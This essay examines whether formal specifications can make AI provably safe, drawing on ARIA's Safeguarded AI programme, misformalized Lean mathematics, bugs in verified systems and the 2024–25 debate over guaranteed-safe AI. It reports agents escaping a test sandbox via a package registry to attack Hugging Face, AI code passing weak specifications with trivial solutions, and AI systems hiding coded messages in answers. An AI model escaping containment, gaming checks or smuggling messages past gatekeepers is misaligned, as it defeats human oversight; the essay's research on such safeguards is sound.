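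ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for AI systems that control physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says that the plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had disproved this. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple, now a technical adviser, has also become more cautious. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) relays an interview in which he said that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that the realistic course is to control and mitigate the risks.

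The tools still have to express specifications. One of Ammann's examples is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. For an electricity grid, "doing nothing" could mean keeping the existing software in charge, handing control to human operators or leaving the grid uncontrolled. The limit means something different in each case, much as the definition of harm depends on which default is chosen.

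Ammann also writes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write specifications and find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how people who disagree about acceptable risk can settle on a specification. Human intent enters this design when the people affected decide what they will accept and when experts express that decision formally. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, then built mathematical models of its processes.

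ARIA has published both theses and its calls for proposals. According to the May 2026 thesis, the programme aims to deliver its central products, a formal language for models and specifications and an open-source toolkit, before it ends in late 2027. The tools were fully funded by May, and a call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July.

This change of scope probably makes the specifications easier to write, although ARIA gives speed and urgency as its reasons. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. Its specification would state which network traffic gets through and would not need to define harm. The cybersecurity call also funds adversarial evaluation. Attackers don't have to keep to the specification's assumptions, so a successful attack on a verified system could reveal a condition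 missing from the specification or a wrong assumption about the hardware.

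## Is mathematics the most favourable case for faithful specification?

Most of the evidence about unfaithful formal statements comes from mathematics, but a firewall rule or a definition of harm is not a theorem. Anyone who takes that evidence as a warning about provably safe AI needs a reason to think that it carries over. One possible reason is that mathematics ought to be the easy case:

1. Mathematics has sharp concepts, a shared library of definitions, experts who agree on what a claim means, no physical world to model, and later results that test earlier ones.
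2. Even there, formal statements often miss the intended claim.
3. Safety specifications for AI systems lack most of these advantages.
4. A task that often goes wrong in favourable conditions goes wrong at least as often in unfavourable ones.
5. So we should expect safety specifications to miss their authors' intent at least as often as formal mathematics does.

Premise 4 is the weakest step because it holds only if the two tasks are otherwise alike, and they differ in which errors matter. Premise 1 also needs a qualification.

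### How favourable mathematics really is

Mathematical concepts start out imprecise. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) give the example of Euler's formula, from about 1750, in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against OpenAI's release of hundreds of machine-written mathematics manuscripts. According to the formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for a solid with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler had in mind solids in one piece without holes or hollows, but the concepts he needed to say so did not exist yet. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame made of four mitred pieces, with the joints counted as edges, gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. If the same frame is cut from a single board, its front and back are each one ring-shaped face and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the answer also depends on what counts as a face. Mathematicians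 took about another century to settle the definition.

Nobody has done comparable work on "harm". DeMillo and Lipton go further and claim that, for truly interesting theorems, refining the definitions never reaches a point where they are known to be correct. The Riemann Hypothesis is a counterexample. Mathematicians had settled its definitions long before Alpöge released his proof, so the Lean and Mathlib communities were able to certify its formal statement the next day. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge conceded that his Lean code was "full of garbage", but the formal statement was Mathlib's.

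That statement shows how much a shared library contributes. It uses the definition of ζ that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Mathlib also contains proofs of the two facts that determine ζ, of its formula as a product over the primes, and of the equation that links ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s).

Even so, the first announced version of the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis left the case s = 1 unchecked. The true ζ has no value there, but Mathlib's version must have one. If that value had been 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and a prover could have "disproved" the hypothesis. Experts outside the project spotted the case, which turned out to be harmless. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* warns that AI systems might exploit corner cases like this one.

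A new statement can fail to express the intended claim even when it uses a good definition. A list of problems in Lean from an American Institute of Mathematics workshop uses Mathlib's ζ and states the Riemann Hypothesis by naming Mathlib's version. Another problem on the list is that distinct zeros of ζ with positive imaginary part are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that rational multiples of them add up to 0 only if every multiple is 0. Number theorists usually conjecture this about the imaginary parts, which is a stronger claim. If three of the imaginary parts satisfied γ₁ + γ₂ = γ₃, the usual conjecture would be false. But if the Riemann Hypothesis holds, each zero has real part 1/2, so the first two zeros minus the third would come to 1/2, not 0, and the Lean version could still be true. The workshop may have intended the weaker claim, and nothing in Mathlib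 can settle whether it did.

A shared library passes its errors on to all its users. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises the theoretical possibility that somebody could "hack" mathematics by subtly changing the formal definition of a key term in a library such as Mathlib.

Mathematics has a more clear-cut advantage in having no physical world to model. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, list four conditions for a safety proof to guarantee anything about a deployed system: the proof checker must be sound, the underlying theory must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must fit that system. Proofs in mathematics depend on the first three conditions but not the fourth because, as Kang and Kim put it, "ζ is not deployed anywhere".

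Their example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left through a registry that was meant to fetch software packages but could also issue requests from the server. A proof of containment could have been valid for a model in which the registry only fetched packages, and the agents would still have escaped. The fault is in the world model, but it also affects the specification, because words such as "input" and "escape" have to refer to particular channels and events in the real system.

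Finally, later work tests a mathematical statement only if people use it. *Formal Conjectures* describes it as notoriously difficult to formalize a problem correctly without also providing a formal proof, and its open problems have no proofs. So the statements that go wrong are often new ones that few people have read and nobody has built on. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had all five advantages and, after the question about s = 1, it was right. This pattern weakens the words "even there" in premise 2, because many of the errors occurred where the advantages were only partly present. But it also makes premise 3 more worrying, because if these advantages make some statements reliable, a safety specification without them probably resembles the unreliable ones.

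### What a bulk error rate predicts

Many of the measured errors come from statements produced in large numbers with little effort on each, such as Aristotle's 823 textbook problems. By contrast, engineers who write a safety specification for a power grid can spend months on a few pages. Such care helps, but at least 14% of the sampled statements in DeepMind's collection were unfaithful despite expert review.

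The published rates also apply to single statements, while a specification usually has many clauses. Suppose each clause has a 1.4% chance of being wrong, a tenth of the rate for DeepMind's contributors, and that errors are independent. A specification with 10 clauses then has a 13% chance of containing at least one error, about the same as a single statement in the collection. With 100 clauses, the chance is 76%. DeMillo and Lipton make the related point that definitions can interact in ways nobody anticipated. A specification with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs of clauses that might conflict or leave a gap between them.

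### Exact statements and sufficient ones

A formal conjecture has to match the intended claim exactly. If it is weaker, a proof doesn't settle the original question, and if it is stronger, a disproof doesn't. A safety specification only has to be sufficient, meaning that everything it permits must be acceptable, though it may also forbid many acceptable things.

This gives designers a freedom that mathematicians rarely have. If engineers can't agree whether the lowest acceptable frequency for a grid is 49.5 or 49.6 hertz, they can specify 49.8 without settling the question. A mathematician could also try to prove a stronger theorem than necessary, but a stronger claim about the zeros of ζ may well be false, and the mathematician can't change the zeros to make it true. An engineer can change the system to meet a stricter rule, for example by making a robot move more slowly. *Automating Formal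 Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) draws a similar distinction between translating a theorem, which must preserve its meaning, and writing a software specification, which must not be so weak that programs pass without doing what people intended.

Engineers can err on the strict side when they simplify a machine for verification. A verifier often can't check every position the machine could occupy, so engineers divide the positions into cells and check the cells. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains how to translate a specification for the simplified model so that a guarantee about the model also holds for the machine. Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, and one cell covers distances from 1.75 to 2.25 metres. The whole cell counts as forbidden because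 part of it is too close. This keeps the guarantee sound, though the robot loses a quarter of a metre of usable floor.

The method starts from a specification someone has already supplied, in this case 2 metres, and doesn't show that 2 metres is enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the more general point that approving a formalization does not prove that it represents the requirement. It allows an exception for requirements that are already formal, such as a precisely defined data format, because the requirement itself can then be the specification.

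DeepMind's audit gives a rough idea of how much this lower standard would help. Of its 14 unfaithful statements, the 4 unprovable ones correspond to safety specifications that no system can meet, so nobody would receive a false guarantee. The 3 weakened ones have the dangerous fault, and the 7 slight shifts could be dangerous too, because a specification can be very hard to meet and still permit something it was meant to forbid. So between 3 and 10 of the 14 might have been dangerous. The balance is worse in miniF2F, where simplified statements far outnumbered unprovable ones.

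Omissions also have different effects in the two fields. A theorem that lacks a condition is often false, so failed attempts to prove it can expose the error. A safety specification is largely a list of things that must not happen, so forgetting one makes the specification weaker and easier to satisfy. The synthetic DNA screening rule that ignored damage to crops had this fault. Designers can be strict about the dangers they think of, but the specification will still be too weak if they overlook others.

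Strictness also has drawbacks. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write program specifications, counts excessive strictness as a separate failure and describes a specification by Gemini 3.1 Pro that rejected correct solutions. Rejecting too many orders may be acceptable for a DNA synthesiser, but an ambulance dispatcher that refuses too many calls is dangerous. When every available action carries some risk, a stricter rule against one harm can permit more of another, so writing a sufficient specification requires deciding how to weigh them.

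### Simple properties and concrete examples

Some safety properties are far simpler than research mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues list several easy cases, including AI chips that work only in a permitted area, stop after a set time or slow down on a remote command. "The chip stops at midnight on 31 December 2027" needs only a clock reading and a comparison, whereas Mathlib's short statement of the Riemann Hypothesis depends on a long construction of ζ. The rule is easy to write because it is narrow, and it doesn't limit what the chip does before midnight. It also relies on the clock, so anyone who can reset the clock can keep using the chip past the deadline even though the chip meets its specification.

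Designers can sometimes avoid a difficult definition by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. For example, it is hard to formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian in a camera image, but a rule that a self-driving car must keep a certain distance from every person can be stated using only positions. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach when individual AI components perform tasks that are hard to formalize.

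People can also test a program's specification on examples. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* involves pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that only required that the two numbers not both be even. It accepts 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3, so one example exposes the error. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends testing specifications, including by fuzzing, which automatically generates many test inputs. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, assembled 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement in ordinary language and a formal version. Each pair is labelled as matching or not, based on running code, a proof or the benchmark that supplied the pair.

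This advantage over mathematics is only partial. Test lemmas do a similar job for mathematical definitions, and a test works only if somebody knows the right answer. Anyone can work out whether 3 and 6 share a factor, but people may not know whether medical advice is harmful until a patient has followed it. Kang and Kim also note that a single violation proves a system unsafe, but passed tests cannot in practice prove it safe, because safety is a claim about every input. Similarly, one bad example shows that a specification is unfaithful, but good examples can't rule out a bad one that nobody tried.

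### Difficulties that mathematics doesn't have

When one of Erdős's questions is ambiguous, mathematicians can state each reading as a separate theorem and work on both. They may disagree about which reading he meant, but they agree on the meaning of each. People who disagree about what counts as harm can't do this if the system has to act. For example, a dispatcher with one ambulance has to choose where to send it before the experts agree on what harm means.

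Circumstances also change, partly because of the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and advise designers to assume that powerful AI will create new situations. A following distance that was safe when other drivers kept clear may be too short once they start to cut in. So a specification can become unfaithful even if nobody edits it. The closest equivalent in Lean is a library update that changes the meaning of a term, and mathematicians can avoid that by keeping the old version.

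Mathematicians found the flaws in DeepMind's collection by reading statements and investigating suspicious proofs, and the errors did little damage. People may first discover a flaw in a safety specification through an accident. Suppose a specification for an electricity grid omits a fault that occurs on one day in 10,000. Operators would wait about 27 years, on average, to see it once. If the resulting harm is severe and irreversible, they need to find the flaw before the fault occurs.

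Later results are also less likely to expose a flaw in a safety specification, because few people derive anything from the specification once a system has passed it. Accidents and attacks can expose some flaws instead. Companies that follow the same industry standard can learn from each other's accidents, and attackers constantly probe security rules, although they have little reason to report the gaps they find.

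### Error rates, impossibility and the need for an audit

The argument does not support the claim that faithful safety specifications are impossible. Mathematicians have written faithful statements of very difficult problems and repaired many unfaithful ones. Some safety properties may still be impossible to specify, perhaps because people have no settled view of what they want, but that conclusion would not follow from mistakes in formal mathematics.

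The argument also doesn't establish an error rate. Showing that safety specifications fail "at least as often" would require sampling them and comparing each one with its intended meaning, as DeepMind did for mathematics. A time limit on a chip is probably easier to state correctly than a research conjecture, while a broad rule against harm in an open-ended setting is probably harder, because it has more clauses, its central term is disputed, and an omission makes it easier to satisfy. Both are judgements, and a figure such as 14% can't be applied to either kind of specification.

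The argument does support a separate audit of the specification. That conclusion requires only that competent authors sometimes write something other than what they mean, and that a proof checker can't detect it. The mathematical record is good evidence for the first, and the second is true in any subject. Despite the advantages of safety specifications, somebody still has to confirm that a supposedly strict rule covers every danger it should, that nobody can reset the chip's clock, and that the test cases include crops as well as people. A mathematician has to look for statements that are too strong as well as too weak. Where refusing to act is safe, a safety auditor can instead spend most of the time looking for things the specification should forbid but doesn't.

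## What has verified software shown about wrong specifications?

Engineers have been proving programs correct for decades. Their work falls between pure mathematics and AI safety, because a program has to work in the physical world, as an AI system does, but its developers usually agree on what it should do. Researchers have also tested and attacked verified programs, so there is a record of what went wrong after the engineers finished their proofs.

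### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one of them crashes. Each came with a machine-checked proof about its protocol, the rules that keep the servers consistent when messages go missing and machines fail. The proofs did not cover the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

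Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, fed the servers duplicated packets and disk errors, and checked whether the bugs of one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi discarded its old snapshot of the data before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
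| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet build tool overlooked crashes of the prover and reported that any program passed, even one that asserted a falsehood |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once |

(One passage of the paper counts four tool bugs, but it describes three, and the total of 16 requires three.)

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Most came from a wrong assumption about the environment the code ran in. Chapar's algorithms, for example, need a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from the verified source. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The function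 was correct in the proof's logic, where memory is unlimited. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim bugs.

IronFleet's specification bug did no damage while the program stayed unchanged. If a client asked the service to add 1 to a counter and the network delivered the request twice, IronFleet's servers ignored the duplicate, but the specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of the program, and the altered version still passed verification. They also proved from the specification alone that a single operation on the counter could leave it at any value. Like a test lemma with an absurd result, this reveals that the specification is missing something without anyone having to run the program.

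IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had promised "linearizability", which means roughly that requests appear to take effect one at a time, and they did not take this to include ignoring duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues think most applications expect linearizability to include this. So specialists disagreed about what a standard technical term covers, and the proof could not settle the question. The developers added a comment to the code to make the omission clear.

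The specification bug in Chapar was in a test program meant to check that anyone who can see the message "Uploaded" can also see the uploaded photo. The programmers should have asserted that the photo was not empty. Instead, they asserted that the message was not empty, in a branch that runs only when the message reads "Uploaded", so the assertion was true whatever the servers did.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs that people had reported in four unverified systems over one year, and 12 of them were protocol bugs. The totals can't be compared directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months is good evidence that the proofs worked. A verified component violates its intended property only if the program has a bug and a flaw in the specification or the verifier lets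 that bug through, whereas a single bug in the shim layer is enough to cause a violation.

### Formulas that pass for no reason

Hardware engineers had met the problem with Chapar's assertion twenty years earlier. They use model checkers, programs that explore every state a circuit design can reach and test whether a formula holds there. A typical requirement is that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement:

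AG (request → AF acknowledge)

Here AG means "in every reachable state", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens". The formula passes if no request can ever occur, either because of a mistake in the design or because the engineers' assumptions about the surrounding circuits rule requests out.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a method for detecting trivial passes in 1997. In their experience, about 20% of formulas passed trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. The 20% is a rule of thumb and applies only to first runs, before engineers have fixed anything.

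The check makes part of the formula as hard as possible to satisfy and runs the model checker again. If we replace "acknowledge" with "false", we get:

AG (request → AF false)

If "false" replaces the acknowledgement in the formula "every request is eventually acknowledged", a design can satisfy the new formula only by never making a request. A design that passes both versions therefore didn't need its acknowledgements to pass the original. Checking any part that occurs only once in a formula takes one extra run, so the check required little enough computation for routine use.

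In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the general idea of vacuity checking as looking for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. They call the IBM paper seminal, although its algorithm handled only a restricted set of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to more expressive formulas, and other researchers followed. Vacuity checks became a common feature of hardware verification tools.

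The check also raises some alarms that users regard as meaningless, as Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. For example, a formula about recovery from a fault may pass trivially because the current design rules out that fault, which the engineers already know. More seriously, the check only examines the parts of a formula that somebody wrote, so it can't flag a missing requirement, such as the rule about duplicates that IronFleet lacked.

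### A Wi-Fi handshake with a proof

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, and derive a fresh encryption key from a shared secret and two random numbers. After the third message, the laptop installs the key, meaning it starts using the key to encrypt packets and sets a packet counter to 0. The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits that disguises each packet, so the laptop must never use the same counter value twice with the same key.

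Researchers published proof sketches for the core of the WPA2 Wi-Fi handshake in 2005 and judged it secure. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, showed how to break it without guessing the password. An attacker between the laptop and the router blocks the laptop's fourth message. The router gets no reply, so it sends its third message again. The laptop then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to 0, so it encrypts new packets with bits it has already used.

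Suppose two packets, m₁ and m₂, are encrypted with the same stream k. The attacker sees m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying ⊕ to these cancels k and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂. If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard web request, they can compute m₂. With one of WPA2's three encryption methods, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions.

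The attacker never learns the key. The earlier analysis covered key secrecy and participant authentication, and the attack violates neither. The analysis did not model the key's installation, so it could not cover a second installation. The specification was partly at fault, because users wanted private traffic and a secret key doesn't guarantee that. The model was also at fault, because it stopped before the laptop used the key.

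The protocol was hard to repair without a better model. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally that their proposed fix would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens published new attacks that got around both fixes. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built a much fuller model in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). It includes repeated messages, key renewal and a power-saving mode that might appear irrelevant to security.

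Cremers and colleagues also had to weaken a standard assumption. Such models traditionally treat encryption as perfect, so that an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted packet. Under that assumption, repeating a counter value would be harmless, and the attack would not appear even in a model where the laptop reinstalls its key. They therefore let their attacker exploit repeated values. Without the fixes, their model reproduced the known attacks. With certain fixes, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, so the model still omits a lot, but it includes the behaviour the attackers had used.

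### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is the core of an operating system. Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code does what an abstract specification requires, and they publish the assumptions of the proof. The proof assumes that the hardware works as they modelled it and that some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. At first it also assumed that the C compiler was correct, but for some processors the developers later removed that assumption by checking the compiled code itself.

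Outsiders can use these lists to see where to look for weaknesses. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018, let attackers infer secret data from small timing differences. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing leaks, so even a perfect proof of the C code does not protect against them.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. Fonseca and colleagues recount that Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers on randomly generated C programs and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of those were in its front end, which the proof did not then cover. Two others involved a PowerPC instruction that stores a number in a 16-bit field. For functions that needed a lot of memory, CompCert generated numbers too large to fit, and its proof allowed this because the formal description of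 the processor set no limit on the field's width. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), a study of weak specifications, lists this error among the specification bugs of verified systems.

The PowerPC bugs were mild because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the oversized numbers. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation stages. CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Extending the proof can address bugs in unverified parts, but when the description of the processor is wrong, someone has to reread the manual.

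### Weak specifications in small programs

Recent studies have looked at much smaller programs, many of them written by AI systems. Several use Dafny, the language of IronFleet. Dafny programmers write conditions on a program's inputs and results next to the code, and an automatic solver checks that the code meets them.

Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. One of their example programs computes the fewest rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given length. Its specification requires only a non-negative answer. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program correctly returns 462. The researchers' tool replaced the program with one line that returns 0, and Dafny accepted that version too.

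The tool searches for such replacements automatically by making small changes to a program, keeping the versions that still pass verification, and running them on sample inputs until one gives a different answer. To show that a specification is strong, it has Dafny prove that any two results the specification allows for the same input are equal. It then adds a plainly false claim and rejects the proof if Dafny accepts that claim too, which is a software version of the vacuity check.

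Of 218 verified programs written by GPT-4 and PaLM 2, 51 (23%) had weak specifications. Human annotators had labelled 19 of those 51 as strong. A larger collection, VeriEquivBench, includes weak specifications on purpose, so its overall rate of weak specifications is not very informative. But among its files with a single program, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak, even though the AI model that wrote them had been asked for strong ones.

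Whether a specification is strong or weak doesn't settle whether it is faithful. A strong specification can require a single answer that is wrong, and a weak one may be exactly right if several answers are acceptable, as when a program may return any shortest route. A certificate of weakness does give a person an input and two different answers that the specification allows, so they can judge whether both should be allowed.

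The other studies have smaller samples or different denominators:

- *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a hand inspection of randomly chosen successes in three verification languages. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The AI models sometimes gave trivial solutions, which were correct under the weak specifications.
- *Re:Form* (2025) classifies 115 failures of AI systems that wrote Dafny programs. In 60 of them the specification was weaker than the reference version, and the program often passed verification anyway. This is a share of failures, not of all programs.
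- *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) rates 169 of 188 AI-written specifications as correct or defensible. Random testing found errors in two that an AI judge had approved.

*AuXSpec* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether proving exposes specification errors. Each of its 300 test problems includes a specification, an executable version of the condition on the result, and a theorem that the two agree. Human review and proof attempts found 14 specification errors. Review alone found nine, each after the theorem had been proved. Such a proof does not expose a mistake that both versions share. Proof attempts alone found two errors, and both methods found the other three.

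### Which defects testing can see

In the systems that experts built, most of the defects found after the proof were in the surrounding shim layer, unverified front end or physical processor. In the small programs, most were weak specifications. This is partly because a small program, such as a function that counts rungs, has no network or disk. The search method also matters. A wrong assumption about the network makes a server crash, which anyone running it can see, but a missing requirement causes no symptoms as long as the program happens to do the right thing. Fonseca and colleagues' count of 11 shim bugs to two specification bugs therefore probably understates the share of specification errors. Silva and colleagues report that a later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug would have let an incorrect program pass.

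IronFleet's programmers made its servers ignore duplicate requests, although the specification didn't require it. Much verified software written by people probably has this kind of extra protection, because the programmers know what the program is for. An AI system that writes code only to satisfy the verifier may not add such protection, and the trivial solutions in the vericoding study are small examples of what can result.

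## Does the specification gap defeat guaranteed-safe AI?

People were already arguing about guaranteed-safe AI in 2024, before most of the evidence about misformalized mathematics existed. Andrew Dickson argued against it in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, did so in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Steve Omohundro also defended guaranteed-safe AI in long comments under Dickson's and Ammann's posts.

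Participants in the debate argue about three separate questions: whether the specification captures what people want, whether the world model fits the world, and whether the proof is practical to produce. They often don't distinguish these questions, although an argument about one may not affect the others.

### Proofs about a model

Dickson's main objection concerns the world model. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about an AI system in the physical world is at best a proof about a rough approximation of that system over a short period. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in an onboard computer system, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have made the computer fail.

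Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but she thinks the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, it might claim only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is true, so is anything that follows from it, and nobody needs to know the exact temperature. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could build cautious models that were also non-vacuous. A model that allows any temperature can't be wrong, but no useful safety property follows from it. Ammann's example of a workable simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulator, where three extra springs stood in for the paddle's soft rubber. She acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error bound, which is what Hatfield-Dodds doubts anyone can supply.

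He also remarked that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This seems unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model being right and monitoring can show that it isn't.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers already rely on simplified models. There are about five million bridges in the world, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. He suggested writing the design rules for bridges in Lean, so that an AI system could prove its design follows them. Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and was confident of being able to build a bridge that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. This objection is about the specification, since following the design rules no longer implies safety once a designer searches for unsafe designs that the rules allow.

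Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He said the bridge example was meant to show only that formal methods can match current practice. Against adversaries, he wants engineers to define a class of attackers and prove that no action available to that class can succeed. But someone still has to choose the class, and any attack outside it is another gap in the specification.

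### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: properties that should always or never hold, a specification of what the system does, the implementation, and reality. Each step from one level to the next can go wrong. He thinks guaranteed-safe AI hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because its proponents now have to convince him that the world model is accurate and the verification sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

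Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them. A commenter who works on such systems adds that proofs limit the possible errors to two kinds, a mismatch between the model and the world or between the specification and the world.

Moving a problem can be progress, as it was for the Riemann Hypothesis, if the specification and the world model are easier to judge than the system itself. They probably are for a time limit on a chip, but a broad definition of harm might be as hard to assess as the behaviour it should govern. Threat modelling doesn't avoid this difficulty, because writing a safety specification already requires a list of dangers, and that list can have the same omissions.

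### Harms that nobody has listed

The critics' most direct objection to specifications is that some harms cannot be defined. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a rule against false content would not cover it.

A commenter under his post gives an example from software, where everything is much more precise. It is feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, but much harder to prove that it will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database server. Stating that requirement exactly would mean describing a bug that nobody has found. The author could instead forbid the program from affecting any other machine, but then it couldn't do most useful work.

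Ammann concedes part of this. She doesn't think guaranteed-safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Designers of these systems can say which states are acceptable without formalizing human preferences in general.

She also describes a design that needs a smaller specification. An advanced AI controller runs the system, and a simple backup controller can take over at any time. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, so it never has to analyse the advanced controller's long-term plans. Suppose the warehouse robot, which must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, moves 0.3 metres per step and needs 0.5 metres to stop. After two more steps towards the wall it must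 still be at least 2.5 metres away, so the backup takes over once the robot is closer than 3.1 metres.

The disagreement over DNA synthesis shows how far this kind of narrowing can go. Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict how a new virus affects people is to simulate a human body for years, while the best simulation in 2022 covered one simple cell for 20 minutes. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark never proposed such a prediction. They assume that a biosafety board keeps a list of permitted sequences, and they want a machine that provably refuses everything else. That rule is easy to state formally, but it leaves all the difficult judgement to the board, with no proof that the sequences on its list are harmless.

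Ammann suggests a more ambitious check, in which a program would compare each virus's proteins with the proteins on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This is deliberately overcautious, and she notes that it would block some useful gene therapies. But it only checks whether a virus can enter a cell, and DNA can do harm in other ways. For example, Dickson mentions that somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a human cell. The wheat virus from the earlier screening example would also pass Ammann's check.

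### Permitting only one answer

A capable AI system might hide something dangerous, such as a coded message, in a solution that passes every check. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If the specification permits k solutions, the choice conveys at most log₂(k + 1) bits, which is 10 bits for 1,023 solutions. Ammann would accept a limit of this kind where uniqueness is too strict a requirement.

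The requirement would also expose many weak specifications, such as the one for the ladder program that Silva and colleagues tested.

One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this standard, and how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Nobody in the thread gave a good answer to the second question. On the first, designers can sometimes make an answer unique by adding an arbitrary rule, such as taking the alphabetically first of the shortest routes. The system then has to prove both that its route is one of the shortest and that it comes first alphabetically among them, which takes more work.

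### The cost of proof

Hatfield-Dodds first argues in his talk that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Ammann largely agrees, but she doesn't think the point affects guaranteed-safe AI, which verifies what a system proposes to do, not its internal workings. Omohundro gives this job to a gatekeeper, a component that checks the AI system's proof before a solution takes effect.

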